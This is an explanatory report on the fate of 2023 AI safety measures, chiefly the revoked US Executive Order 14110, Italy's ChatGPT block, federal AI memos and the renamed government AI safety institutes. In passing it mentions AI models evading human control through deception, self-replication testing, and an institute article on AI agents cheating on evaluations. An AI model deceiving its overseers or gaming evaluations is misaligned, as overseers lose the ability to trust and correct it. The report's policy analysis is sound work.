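# What became of the AI safety policies adopted in 2023

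## What was adopted in 2023 and what counts as lasting

On 30 November 2022 the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot that wrote fluent answers to almost any question. Over the next year or so, governments and AI companies adopted an unusual number of measures meant to make AI safer. The US president signed a long executive order on AI safety. Britain and the United States founded institutes to test AI models, China brought rules for generative AI into force, seven leading companies made promises at the White House, and the European Union agreed on the terms of a broad AI law. By the end of 2025 the American order had been revoked and both institutes had been renamed, while the European law had been enacted. Whether that is a bad record depends a good deal on what counts as lasting.

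The *surprise window* is the period from ChatGPT's release to the EU deal of December 2023, when leaps in AI that few politicians had foreseen drove policy. The *2023 measures* are the laws, orders, institutions, commitments and pledges on AI safety that were adopted, or at least agreed politically, in that period.

### The surprise window

ChatGPT set records as the fastest-growing technology product in history, according to *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (HISTORY.com Editors, 2025). Within four months, 58 percent of American adults had heard of it, according to Pew polling cited in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025). On 14 March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a stronger model. Eight days later, the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (Future of Life Institute, 2023) called on all AI labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4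 for at least six months. It had 27,565 signatures by early May. No government ordered such a pause and no leading lab began one.

Governments began to act that spring. Action by Italy's data protection authority kept ChatGPT out of the country for about four weeks. Britain put £100 million into a new Foundation Model Taskforce, and the G7 began talks on generative AI called the Hiroshima AI Process. Kraus recalls that by late May, OpenAI's chief executive had testified before Congress and warned of human extinction.

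The first lasting texts date from July. That month, China's internet regulator and six other state bodies issued interim rules for generative AI services, which took effect on 15 August. On 21 July the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies. *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), a client note from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

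Most of the rest came within six weeks in the autumn. On 30 October, President Biden signed the order on "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy" AI, *Executive Order 14110* (2023), and the G7 issued its code of conduct for AI developers. On 1 November, at a summit at Bletchley Park, the UK government (2023) announced that the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, had agreed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. A smaller group backed cooperation on safety testing the next day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and a set of leading AI companies, but not China. A ministerial statement to the UK Parliament adds that Britain had launched an AI Safety Institute, commissioned a report on the state of the science under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and encouraged frontier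 developers to publish their safety policies. The United States launched its own institute in November.

The EU acted last. eucrim's *Spotlight AI Act* records that negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, announced a provisional agreement on the AI Act on 9 December. The Act doesn't fit the idea of a surprise well. The European Commission had proposed it in April 2021, and the Council's negotiating text dates from 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT, according to the chronology in the European Audiovisual Observatory's *EU Institutions reached agreement on AI Act*. The idea of extending the law to general-purpose models was also older than ChatGPT. Kraus points out that France had proposed it about 18 months before joining Germany and Italy to oppose it in late 2023. The surprise window therefore decided what would be in the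 final text of a law that was already under way.

### The measures and what can end them

| Date | Measure | Who adopted it | Instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023, in force 15 August | Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services | Cyberspace Administration of China and six other state bodies | Binding administrative rules |
| 21 July 2023 | White House commitments | Seven AI companies; more joined in September | Voluntary commitment |
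| Autumn 2023 | Companies' own frontier safety policies | Individual developers | Voluntary commitment |
| 30 October 2023 | Executive Order 14110 | President Biden | Executive order |
| 30 October 2023 | Hiroshima Process code of conduct | G7 | Declaration, with voluntary guidance for companies |
| 1 November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU | Declaration |
| 2 November 2023 | Bletchley statement on safety testing | Ten countries, the EU and leading AI companies | Declaration, with company support |
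| November 2023 | UK AI Safety Institute | UK government | Agency |
| November 2023 | US AI Safety Institute | US Department of Commerce | Agency |
| 9 December 2023 | EU AI Act (political agreement) | European Parliament and Council | Statute, after formal passage in 2024 |

Several of the table's ten rows have related origins, so a survival rate computed from the table would not rest on ten independent cases. The British institute grew out of the Foundation Model Taskforce. Kraus reports that Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, said the G7 code drew heavily on the company commitments of July.

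The table also leaves out proposals that were not adopted, including the pause letter and some bills. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) lists a Canadian AI act that failed in committee and a 2023 Brazilian bill that had passed the senate but was not yet law in February 2025. Proposals that failed politically before adoption cannot be reversed later, so a record of adopted measures will make that year's ideas look somewhat more durable than they were as a whole.

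The last column matters because each instrument can end in a different way. A statute ends when a legislature repeals it, a court strikes it down, or it reaches an expiry date set in its text. An executive order is a president's instruction to the executive branch, and any later president can cancel it with a signature. Executive Order 14110 appears in the U.S. Code, the official compilation of federal statutes, as a note under the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. Congress passed that act, so cancelling the order does not change it.

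How long an agency lasts depends partly on who created it. Only a legislature can abolish an agency created by statute, but if a minister or department head created it, as with both of the 2023 institutes, a successor can close it, rename it or give it other work. Either kind of agency can also shrink for lack of money.

A voluntary commitment ends when the company stops keeping it, or under whatever terms its text contains. In the July text, the White House's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies to manage the risks* (2023), the companies intend their promises to hold until regulations on substantially the same issues come into force. The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), has the same term. (Breaking such a promise can have legal consequences in the United States, since the Federal Trade Commission can treat a false public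 promise as a deceptive practice.) Other pledges have a fixed end date. At the Munich Security Conference in 2024, too late for the table, AI companies signed an accord on protecting elections, and Kraus notes that it expired at the end of that year with no effort to replace it.

A declaration is not legally binding, so nobody needs to repeal it. It ends when the governments that adopted it stop acting on it, though the text can stay on an official website for decades afterwards.

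China's rules fall between these types. They bind companies as a statute would, but administrative bodies issued them and can replace them without a vote in the legislature.

### Six fates and four checks

For each measure there are six possible fates:

- *Survived*: it is still in force or in operation, and does substantially what its makers adopted it to do.
- *Revoked*: someone with authority over it ended it by a deliberate formal act.
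- *Renamed*: it continues under a new title, with or without a change of function.
- *Diluted*: it is still in place but requires less than the original did in the same circumstances.
- *Left unimplemented*: nobody withdrew it, and nobody carried it out.
- *Adopted again*: it ended or lapsed, and a later act substantially re-created it.

These categories overlap. An institute can have both a new name and a weaker mandate, and a policy can be "adopted again" only after something else has happened to it. The words "in the same circumstances" are there because requirements often vary with the model. A company dilutes its policy if it rewrites it so that the same model would need fewer tests, but not if it runs fewer tests because its new model is less capable. "Left unimplemented" needs similar caution because laws often take effect in stages, and an obligation that starts in 2027 doesn't count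 as unimplemented in 2025.

A single label still leaves out a lot, so it helps to check four things separately. *Legal force* is whether the text still binds the people it originally bound (a declaration never legally bound anyone). *Function* is whether anyone still does the work. *Resources* are the staff, money and access to models that the work needs. *Name* is the easiest to check and usually the least informative.

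The American order shows that the first two can differ widely. It lost its legal force on 20 January 2025, according to *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from NIST, the federal standards agency that housed the US institute. A month later, Casper and colleagues still counted that institute as existing, though they did not know whether it would stay open. They also described a rule on reporting models and computing power that the Department of Commerce had proposed in response to the order. The rule was still only a proposal, so it had not taken effect while the order was in force.

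Names are an equally unreliable guide. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025. Kraus grants that the change could be called mostly cosmetic, but adds that the institute also dropped its work on bias, which it had pledged in 2023 to study. A few months later the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and was newly tasked with protecting American technology from burdensome foreign regulation. The two name changes thus accompanied rather different changes in function. An institute could also keep its name and mandate but lose half its testers without any announcement, and the loss would show only in its budget or staff list.

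### Italy's block on ChatGPT

The Italian case is a good test of these definitions because it appeared to be over in a month. It was a data protection order rather than a safety measure like those in the table, but it had a clear demand and a clear end.

On 30 March 2023 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing Italian users' personal data. It used its power to limit processing under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The authority's internal rules let its president use that power alone in urgent cases, and the full board ratified the decision on 8 April. The order concerned data, although many people called it a ban on ChatGPT. OpenAI itself then blocked access for users in Italy, as the European Audiovisual Observatory records.

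After a video call with OpenAI's managers, the Garante's board set out nine terms in its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). Seven were due by 30 April. OpenAI had to publish a notice explaining how it used people's data to train its models, and show a notice to Italian users at sign-up. Its legal ground for training on users' data had to change from a contract to consent or "legitimate interest". It had to offer separate tools for objecting to the use of data obtained from third parties, for users to object to training on their own data, and for correcting or erasing false output about a person. It also had to ask users in Italy for their age. The other two terms were a public information campaign in the Italian media, due by 15 May, and a plan for proper age verification, due by 31 May, with rollout to start by 30 September.

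ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April. Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI said it had met the conditions. ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023) quotes a statement from the regulator, the Garante, noting that the company had made additional information available across Europe and in some cases beyond it, so the effect extended well beyond Italy.

Was the block reversed? On a literal reading of the definitions it comes close to "revoked", since the authority that imposed it also ended its effect by a formal act. But that puts it in the same box as Biden's order, which seems wrong. When President Trump rescinded that order, its demands went with it. The Garante stood down because OpenAI had met the demands, and it had announced this logic beforehand in a press release, the Garante's *ChatGPT*: once the company complied, the urgency behind the order would be gone. (The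 Italian text of the release has the authority *suspending* the order, where the English version has it "lift" the order. The decision itself uses "suspend", and the board kept the right to step in again if OpenAI's changes proved inadequate.)

A measure should not count as reversed if it ends because its target did what it demanded. From then on, what matters is whether the change it demanded stays in place. The same rule covers the White House commitments, which would end on their own terms if binding rules on the same subjects came into force. That would be a success.

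A reasonable objection is that the regulator set the conditions for lifting its own order, and arguably made them easy to meet. The age check that reopened the service relied on whatever age the user typed in. OpenAI could choose "legitimate interest" as its legal ground, and the Garante put off deciding whether that ground was good enough. When it finished its inquiry in late 2024, it found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis and fined the company €15 million, as ABC News reported in *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. "The demand was met" therefore means only that OpenAI had taken seven steps by the end of April 2023, while the underlying dispute was still open.

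The ban was lifted, but the individual demands had mixed results. OpenAI met the first seven, at least well enough for the Garante to let the service reopen. It did not carry out the ninth, the information campaign, according to the regulator. ADVANT Nctm's *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority's Order* (2026), an analysis from an Italian law firm, lists the missing campaign among the grounds for the fine, along with the lack of age verification systems. On 18 March 2026 the Court of Rome annulled the fine because Ireland's regulator had become the competent authority before the Garante ruled. The judges did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the law, and the law firm expects the Irish regulator to take up the allegations.

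### Two dates for the audit

The fine also shows how much a judgement about whether a measure lasted can depend on the date it is made. *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (Cross-Border Data Forum, 2026) reports that the same court had suspended the fine on 21 March 2025. At the end of 2025 the fine still existed but had no effect, and a reasonable observer could have expected it to take effect again. By December 2026 the court had annulled it.

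Earlier reviews of the 2023 measures also became outdated, though all three discussed here had their facts right when they were written. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, reviewed the main measures in December 2024. He found Biden's order at risk but still in force, the new British government mostly keeping its predecessor's promises, and the EU law passed but unpopular in the member states that matter most for AI. Biden's order was revoked seven weeks later. Casper and colleagues wrote in February 2025, when it was uncertain whether the American institute would survive. By August, when Kraus described a general retreat from AI safety among liberal democracies, the institute was operating under another name.

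This report uses two audit dates, 31 December 2025 and early December 2026, because a measure's status can change between them. The first date is two years after the surprise window closed and nearly a year into the Trump administration, which is late enough to catch the first round of reversals but too early to catch any repair made in 2026. A measure that ended in 2025 and came back in 2026 is "revoked" on the first date and "adopted again" on the second. A law that was intact at the end of 2025 can also lose some of its requirements during 2026, before they apply.

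## Revoked: the US executive order of October 2023

Executive Order 14110 was in force for 448 days before President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. At 110 pages, it was the longest executive order in American history, according to *How Has the White House AI Executive Order Delivered on Its Promises* (2024), a review from the Washington think tank Brookings. "Revoked" accurately describes the order as a whole at the end of 2025, but it poorly describes what became of the more than a hundred instructions the order contained.

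### What the order required

Most of the instructions were one-off tasks for federal agencies, usually with a deadline. The Treasury had 150 days to publish a report on AI and cybersecurity in finance. The Pentagon had 120 days to commission a study of AI and biological risk from the National Academies, the country's main scientific advisory body. Some tasks required little, such as the State Department's, which only had to "consider" new visa criteria for exchange visitors.

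Other duties had no end date. Agencies that regulate critical infrastructure had to assess the AI risks in their sectors at least once a year. Each agency had to appoint a chief AI officer. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had to set minimum safeguards for government AI that affects people's rights or safety, and keep them up to date.

Only a few provisions were aimed at companies. Developers of the most powerful models and owners of very large computing clusters had to report on them to the government. The Department of Commerce also had to propose rules under which American cloud providers would report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used in cyberattacks. The cloud provision built on an order Trump had signed on 19 January 2021, the day before he left office. Nothing in the 2023 order required a licence to train a model or let an official block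 its release.

### The reporting rule

Congress had not passed an AI safety law, so Biden needed an existing statute that could bind companies. He used the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president collect information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to study whether American industry can support national defence. The Commerce Department argued in a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) that makers of military equipment and cybersecurity software were already using AI, so the government needed to know which powerful models existed, how reliable they were and whether an adversary could steal or misuse them.

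The order applied to "dual-use foundation models", meaning general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) that perform well at tasks posing a serious security risk, or could easily be modified to do so. The text in the Federal Register gives three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards.

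That definition is hard to apply to a model that doesn't exist yet, and companies had to report training runs while still planning them. So the order used training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run, as a stand-in. Until Commerce chose other criteria, the reporting requirement covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower, probably because specialised biology models are much smaller than chatbots and may be dangerous at that size.

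The order required owners to report computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real training runs fall well short of the theoretical maximum, so several weeks is more realistic. At full speed, the same cluster would reach the biological threshold in less than 17 minutes.

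Developers above the threshold had to describe their current and planned training and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers. They had to disclose who owned and held the model's weights (its parameters) and how they guarded them. They also had to share the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm. NIST was supposed to write guidance for those tests. Until it did, companies had to share the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influencing real or virtual events, and self-replication.

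Commerce had 90 days to start collecting this information. It sent a mandatory survey to companies on 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline. The proposed rule, which would have turned the survey into a regular duty, followed on 11 September. It changed several details:

| | Executive Order 14110 | Proposed rule of September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General models | More than 10^26 operations | The same |
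| Biological models | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Computing clusters | 10^20 operations per second, in one data centre, with links above 100 gigabits per second | 10^20 operations per second, with links above 300 gigabits per second; no single-site condition |
| Timing | "On an ongoing basis" | Every quarter, covering plans for the next six months |

Under the proposal, a company would email a short notice to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that also runs export controls. The bureau would send back detailed questions, which the company would have to answer within 30 days. A company with nothing more to report would still have to confirm that for seven consecutive quarters. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that all or virtually all models then in use fell below the model threshold.

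### How much was finished by January 2025

By the Biden administration's own account, agencies met every deadline in the order's first year. In January 2024, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) reported that agencies had completed all the actions due within 90 days. On the order's first anniversary, the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) reported that they had completed every action due in the first year, more than a hundred in total.

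Outside checks were narrower. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined 13 requirements due by March 2024, and its *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) rated all 13 as fully implemented. These requirements covered managing AI and hiring AI staff inside government, so the audit did not test company reporting or biosecurity. Two of the 13 only required an agency to consider something.

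A requirement could be counted as "fully implemented" even if it was met late. The General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing, had until January 2024 to issue a framework for approving new cloud technologies. GAO found that the agency finalised the framework on 27 June. The White House had already reported in January that every 90-day action was complete, perhaps because it counted a draft.

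*Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI*, a line-by-line record from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), counts 150 distinct requirements in the order. Of the 21 due by the 90-day mark, HAI could verify 11 as fully implemented and another eight as in progress. Its researchers worked from public information, so they may have missed work that agencies did but didn't publish.

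The status column in the Stanford HAI tracker was last updated on 18 June 2024, so the White House's figure is the fullest count for the final seven months. The White House was reporting on its own work, but I would still put some weight on the figure because GAO found no failures where it looked. At least one deadline was still to come, as the National Science Foundation had 540 days, until April 2025, to set up four new AI research institutes.

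### Two orders in four days

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, in a document that revoked more than 70 orders and memoranda. In the list published in the Federal Register (2025), it comes between an order that ended Covid vaccination requirements for federal workers and one that imposed sanctions over violence in the West Bank. In the opening statement of purpose, Trump criticised diversity programmes, border policy and climate rules but did not mention AI. He also told the heads of two White House policy councils to review everything the government had done under any of the revoked orders, and to rescind, replace or amend it as appropriate.

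Three days later Trump signed an order about AI, Executive Order 14179, also in the Federal Register (2025). It assigned a second review to different officials: his science adviser, his special adviser for AI and crypto, and his national security adviser. They had to identify any action taken under Biden's order that was, or might be, an obstacle to American "global AI dominance". Agencies would then suspend, revise or rescind those actions, as far as the law allowed. If they couldn't do so immediately, they were to grant every available exemption until they could. The budget office had 60 days to revise its two memos on federal AI use.

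The second order therefore left actions taken under Biden's order in place unless somebody identified them as obstacles. Neither order required the reviewers to publish their findings, so other evidence is needed to establish what happened to each part of Biden's order.

### Company reporting

The order's instruction to Commerce to collect reports ended on 20 January, but the department's proposed reporting rule did not formally end with it. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) reproduces the department's spring 2025 list of planned regulations, which still includes the rule, at the final-rule stage. Its status after that is unclear. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's summary of a later agenda, *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, doesn't list the rule as pending, completed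 or withdrawn, but the summary covers only rules that affect international trade, so the omission proves little.

The revocation ended the order's reporting duty, and the rule that would have made reporting routine was not implemented. Companies had already answered one mandatory survey under the duty.

Oddly, the legal power to ask for the reports outlived the order. The bureau's proposal relied on authority that an earlier order, Executive Order 13603, had delegated to Commerce, and Trump's list of revocations doesn't include that one. Commerce could have sent out another survey on 21 January 2025 without any new law. It had lost only the instruction to do so. (Trump returned to the subject on 2 June 2026 with a new order on advanced AI, which Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement in Executive Order* (2026) records as including a monitoring requirement.)

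### The budget office's memos

In March 2024 the budget office issued memo M-24-10, which governed how agencies used AI. Brookings called it perhaps the most consequential product of the order. A second memo, M-24-18, followed in September and governed how agencies bought AI.

M-24-10 required agencies to apply minimum safeguards to "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI, such as a system that helps decide who gets a benefit, by 1 December 2024. Without an extension or waiver, they had to stop using any such system that lacked the safeguards. Biden's order had listed the kinds of safeguard to include: consulting the public, checking data quality, looking for discrimination, telling people about the use of AI, monitoring the system, and letting a human reconsider a bad decision.

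Agencies seem to have taken the memo seriously. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* found that 86 percent of large agencies had filed the required compliance plan or a written determination about their AI use. Only 12 percent of the agencies covered by a comparable requirement in a 2019 order had published a plan.

In April 2025 the budget office replaced both memos, as GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records. The replacements, M-25-21 and M-25-22, kept several earlier requirements. Agencies must still have a chief AI officer, which Biden's order had made a general requirement, and publish an annual inventory of their AI uses, a duty that dates from Trump's first term. M-25-21 merged the two old categories of risky systems into one, "high-impact AI", and still requires minimum safeguards for them: testing before use, an impact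 assessment, monitoring, human oversight and a route of appeal.

Most of the requirements the new memo dropped concerned fairness and notice. It removed the specific duties to look for and reduce algorithmic discrimination, and the duty to notify people when AI contributed to a decision against them. It also reset the deadline, giving agencies a year to put the safeguards in place.

"Diluted" describes the change better than "revoked", even though the old memos were formally rescinded. In December 2024, M-24-10 required an agency using AI to screen benefit claims to check the system for discrimination. In December 2025, M-25-21 did not require that check for the same system, and the deadline for the remaining safeguards was still four months away. Ordinary civil rights law applied on both dates.

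GAO counted 94 government-wide AI requirements in force in July 2025, drawn from five laws, six executive orders and three guidance documents. Trump issued all six orders. Some of the requirements resembled those under Biden's order but had a different legal basis.

### NIST guidance, shared computing and DNA screening

Biden's order gave NIST 270 days to write two companion documents to its existing guidance, one on the risks of generative AI and one on developing AI software securely. NIST published both in July 2024. They were already voluntary, so the revocation took no legal force away from them, and they count as having survived. Separate guidance on preventing the misuse of dual-use models was still a draft when the order was revoked in January 2025.

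NIST's broader work on AI risk didn't depend on Biden's order. GAO's list for July 2025 still includes duties to support standards for trustworthy AI and to maintain a risk management framework. But that same month, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework.

The order required the National Science Foundation to launch a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives academics access to computing power, data and models that they couldn't otherwise afford. The foundation launched it in January 2024. The pilot survived the order's revocation, probably because it also fitted the new policy. Trump's action plan supported the project, and in 2025 the foundation invited bids to run a longer-term operations centre for it.

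DNA screening has the most confusing record. Companies that make DNA to order screen requests by checking whether the sequence comes from something dangerous and whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. Biden's order directed the White House science office to write a screening framework, and required agencies that fund life-science research to make their grantees buy only from companies that followed it. The order did not directly require the companies to screen.

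The science office published the framework in April 2024, and the condition on grantees was due to start in spring 2025. But on 5 May 2025, Trump signed a separate order on the safety of biological research. It gave the science office 90 days to revise or replace the framework, and called for enforcement terms that the original lacked. The deadline passed in August without a new version. At the end of 2025, this part of the 2023 order is best described as unimplemented, although both administrations had said they wanted screening.

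### What revocation does to a finished task

By January 2025, agencies had finished most of the tasks that had deadlines under the order. Revoking it could not undo reports that were already written, so it is unclear how much was left to revoke.

Revoking the order changed almost nothing for a study or a one-time report, beyond ending any duty to update it. But the budget memos had continuing effects. Trump implicitly recognised this in his second order when he told the budget office to revise them, which would have been unnecessary if they had lapsed with Biden's order. M-24-10, which Biden's order had called for, remained in place for about ten weeks after that order was revoked.

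If Commerce had completed the reporting rule in December 2024, revoking the order would not have repealed it, and the department would normally have needed a new rulemaking to do so. But the AI Diffusion Rule, a regulation on exports of AI chips that Commerce issued in January 2025, suggests that this protection is limited in practice. On 13 May Commerce announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it, according to GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026). The formal rescission was still only a planned item on the spring agenda. Commerce could also have stopped enforcing a completed reporting rule, leaving companies legally bound to send in notices but nobody at the bureau following up with questions.

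The government still had the answers to the January 2024 survey after the revocation, but they described companies' models and plans at that time. AI changes so fast that such information loses most of its value within about a year.

Completed one-off tasks should not count as reversals, because under the rule from the Italian case, a demand that ended because somebody met it was not reversed. They should not count as survivors either, since a report delivered in 2024 does not still have an effect in 2025 merely because it exists. Two simpler ways of counting are not very informative. If every instruction gets equal weight, the revocation barely mattered, because agencies had already done most of what the order required. If only the order's legal status counts, everything was lost.

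The loss of the order's continuing duties was serious, because a reporting system is useful mainly for its future reports. Company reporting, which stopped, was the only part of the order through which the government would have regularly learned what the leading developers were about to train.

### The reasons for revoking it, and the replies

Trump's order of 23 January gives two reasons for the revocation: existing AI policies acted as "barriers to American AI innovation", and AI systems should be free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The Republican platform of July 2024 had already promised to repeal Biden's order on much the same grounds.

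The complaint about barriers looks weak when applied to the reporting rule. The bureau expected compliance to take about 5,000 hours a year across all respondents. If 15 companies had to report, that is roughly 330 hours each, or about two months of one employee's time, at some of the richest companies in the world. The bureau was proposing the rule and may well have underestimated the time, but even ten times as many hours would hardly slow down a frontier developer. Other parts of the order were meant to speed AI up by easing visas for AI experts, funding research, and discouraging agencies from banning generative AI outright.

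The complaint is stronger if it is about where the order was heading. Biden had asked the Department of Homeland Security to recommend ways of regulating or overseeing the training and release of models that might help with weapons of mass destruction. He had also told officials to take steps towards making AI safety guidelines mandatory for critical infrastructure. The bureau expected the reporting rule to cover more companies over time. Given these plans, a developer could reasonably see the quarterly emails as the start of more regulation.

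Critics also objected to the design. Omaar (2024), writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, criticised the use of computing thresholds in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*. Others thought a law about defence production was a weak legal basis for collecting safety tests from chatbot companies. Biden's order allowed for the first problem by telling Commerce to update the thresholds regularly. The courts could have ruled on the second, or Congress could have settled it by passing its own reporting law.

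The charge of ideological bias fits some parts of the order much better than others. One section dealt with equity and civil rights, and an administration that disagreed with it was entitled to change it. But reports on biological weapons, hacking and self-replication have little to do with that dispute. Trump could have cut the equity section and kept the reporting duty. On 23 January he ordered a review designed to make this kind of distinction, but he had already revoked the whole order.

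Casper and colleagues argue more generally that governments which want evidence before they regulate should start with rules that produce it, such as duties to document and report. On that view, sceptics of AI risk had more reason to keep the reporting rule than any other part of the order, because the reports could have shown that the dangers were exaggerated. Without the rule, federal officials depended largely on companies' willingness to share test results before releasing a model, mainly through voluntary agreements with the US AI Safety Institute.

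## Renamed: the government AI safety institutes

The voluntary testing agreements outlasted both Biden's order and the name of the institute that signed them. The American institute was called the AI Safety Institute from November 2023, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since autumn 2026. The British institute and the international network to which both belong have also been renamed, and none of the three current names includes the word "safety".

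A minister can rename a body just to protect it from colleagues who want to close it. Whether the people who relied on the old body can still get the same things from the new one is a better guide to what changed than the name. AI companies wanted skilled testers and one office to deal with, officials wanted to know what a model could do before its release, and everyone else depended on the institute's publications. The relevant comparisons are therefore mandate, staff, budget, access to unreleased models and publications. In the United States, some of these grew while others shrank.

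### The American institute in 2024

The Department of Commerce put the institute inside NIST and gave it the job of advancing "the science of AI safety" and addressing the risks of advanced AI. The institute could not require anyone to hand over a model. Its access to the leading developers' models began with memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic, which NIST announced on 29 August 2024 in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Each company agreed to a framework for giving the institute its major new models before and after public release. The institute would study how to measure and reduce the models' risks, and it planned to work closely with the British institute in suggesting safety improvements to the companies.

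Late that year the two institutes published results from joint tests of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1. Anyone could read what the testers had tried and roughly how the models had done, instead of having only the developer's account. NIST still lists both tests among its news.

The institute also chaired the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) Taskforce, a group of government experts. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists among the founding members the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy with ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. A standards agency has few people who know how to build a nuclear weapon or culture a dangerous virus, so the institute needed these partners to judge how good a chatbot's answers on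 those subjects were.

All this ran on little money. Congress had set aside up to $10 million for the institute in 2024.

### The mandate of June 2025

The institute's first months under Trump were uncertain. Its director left in February 2025, and the administration did not include the institute in the delegation to an AI summit in Paris. It narrowly escaped large cuts by the administration's cost-cutting team, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership*. In May the administration was planning a new name that still contained "safety", and a draft press release gave the institute largely the same duties as before.

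On 3 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Department of Commerce's *AI Safety Institute* page lists the statement under a headline calling the centre "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. A week earlier, he had described the centre's purpose differently. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that he said at an awards ceremony that people want somewhere to go to ask "Is this a safe model?", and added that the government would not regulate the answer.

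The new mandate kept some of the old tasks and added others:

| | AI Safety Institute, 2024 | CAISI, from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Advance the science of AI safety and address the risks of advanced AI | Be industry's main contact in government for testing and research on commercial AI |
| Risks to test for | "A range of risk areas" | "Demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons |
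| Foreign AI | No separate task in its official description | Assess rivals' systems, including for backdoors and foreign influence |
| Work abroad | Joint work with Britain and an international network | Resist "burdensome" foreign regulation and secure American dominance in standards |
| Companies' participation | Voluntary | Voluntary |

If the centre read the phrase "demonstrable risks" strictly, it would have to wait for evidence that often only its own tests could supply. Testers can already check whether a model helps somebody write malicious code, but it is much harder to demonstrate in advance that a future model would escape its developer's control, one of the three dangers named in Biden's order. The centre doesn't seem to have read it that way. Its research blog has an article on how AI agents cheat on evaluations, which bears directly on whether people can trust a model's behaviour.

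The second-to-last row shows the biggest change. The centre, which tests American models, is now also supposed to protect the companies that make them from foreign rules. These duties could conflict if, for example, the centre found a serious flaw in a model while European regulators were deciding how strictly to treat it. But the old institute also had the task of helping to "accelerate safe AI innovation", so the contrast with 2024 is smaller than the two names make it seem.

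Most observers at the time described the change as minor. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* judged the primary role to be "more or less the same". *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (MacKenzie), a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the change a continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name". The group wanted the institute to survive and so had a reason to stress continuity, but the organisation chart supports its claim. NIST (2025) confirmed in slides from June that the centre would stay inside the agency and keep working with its other AI programmes.

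### More models to test

The clearest evidence for continuity came on 5 May 2026, when the centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Five large American developers had now agreed to government testing. NIST presented the new agreements in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* as building on its earlier partnerships, so it evidently regarded the institute and the centre as one body. It also reported that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. That is about two a month if the count starts with the first agreements in August 2024.

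The tests also seem to have become more demanding. Developers often give the centre versions of their models with the safeguards weakened or removed. When a normal chatbot refuses to help with a nerve agent, the tester learns that the refusal training works but not how much the model knows. When the safeguards are gone, the tester can measure how much help an attacker would get after breaking them. The new agreements also support testing in classified settings, where experts can compare a model's answers with secret information about weapons. The TRAINS Taskforce also grew to include more than ten agencies.

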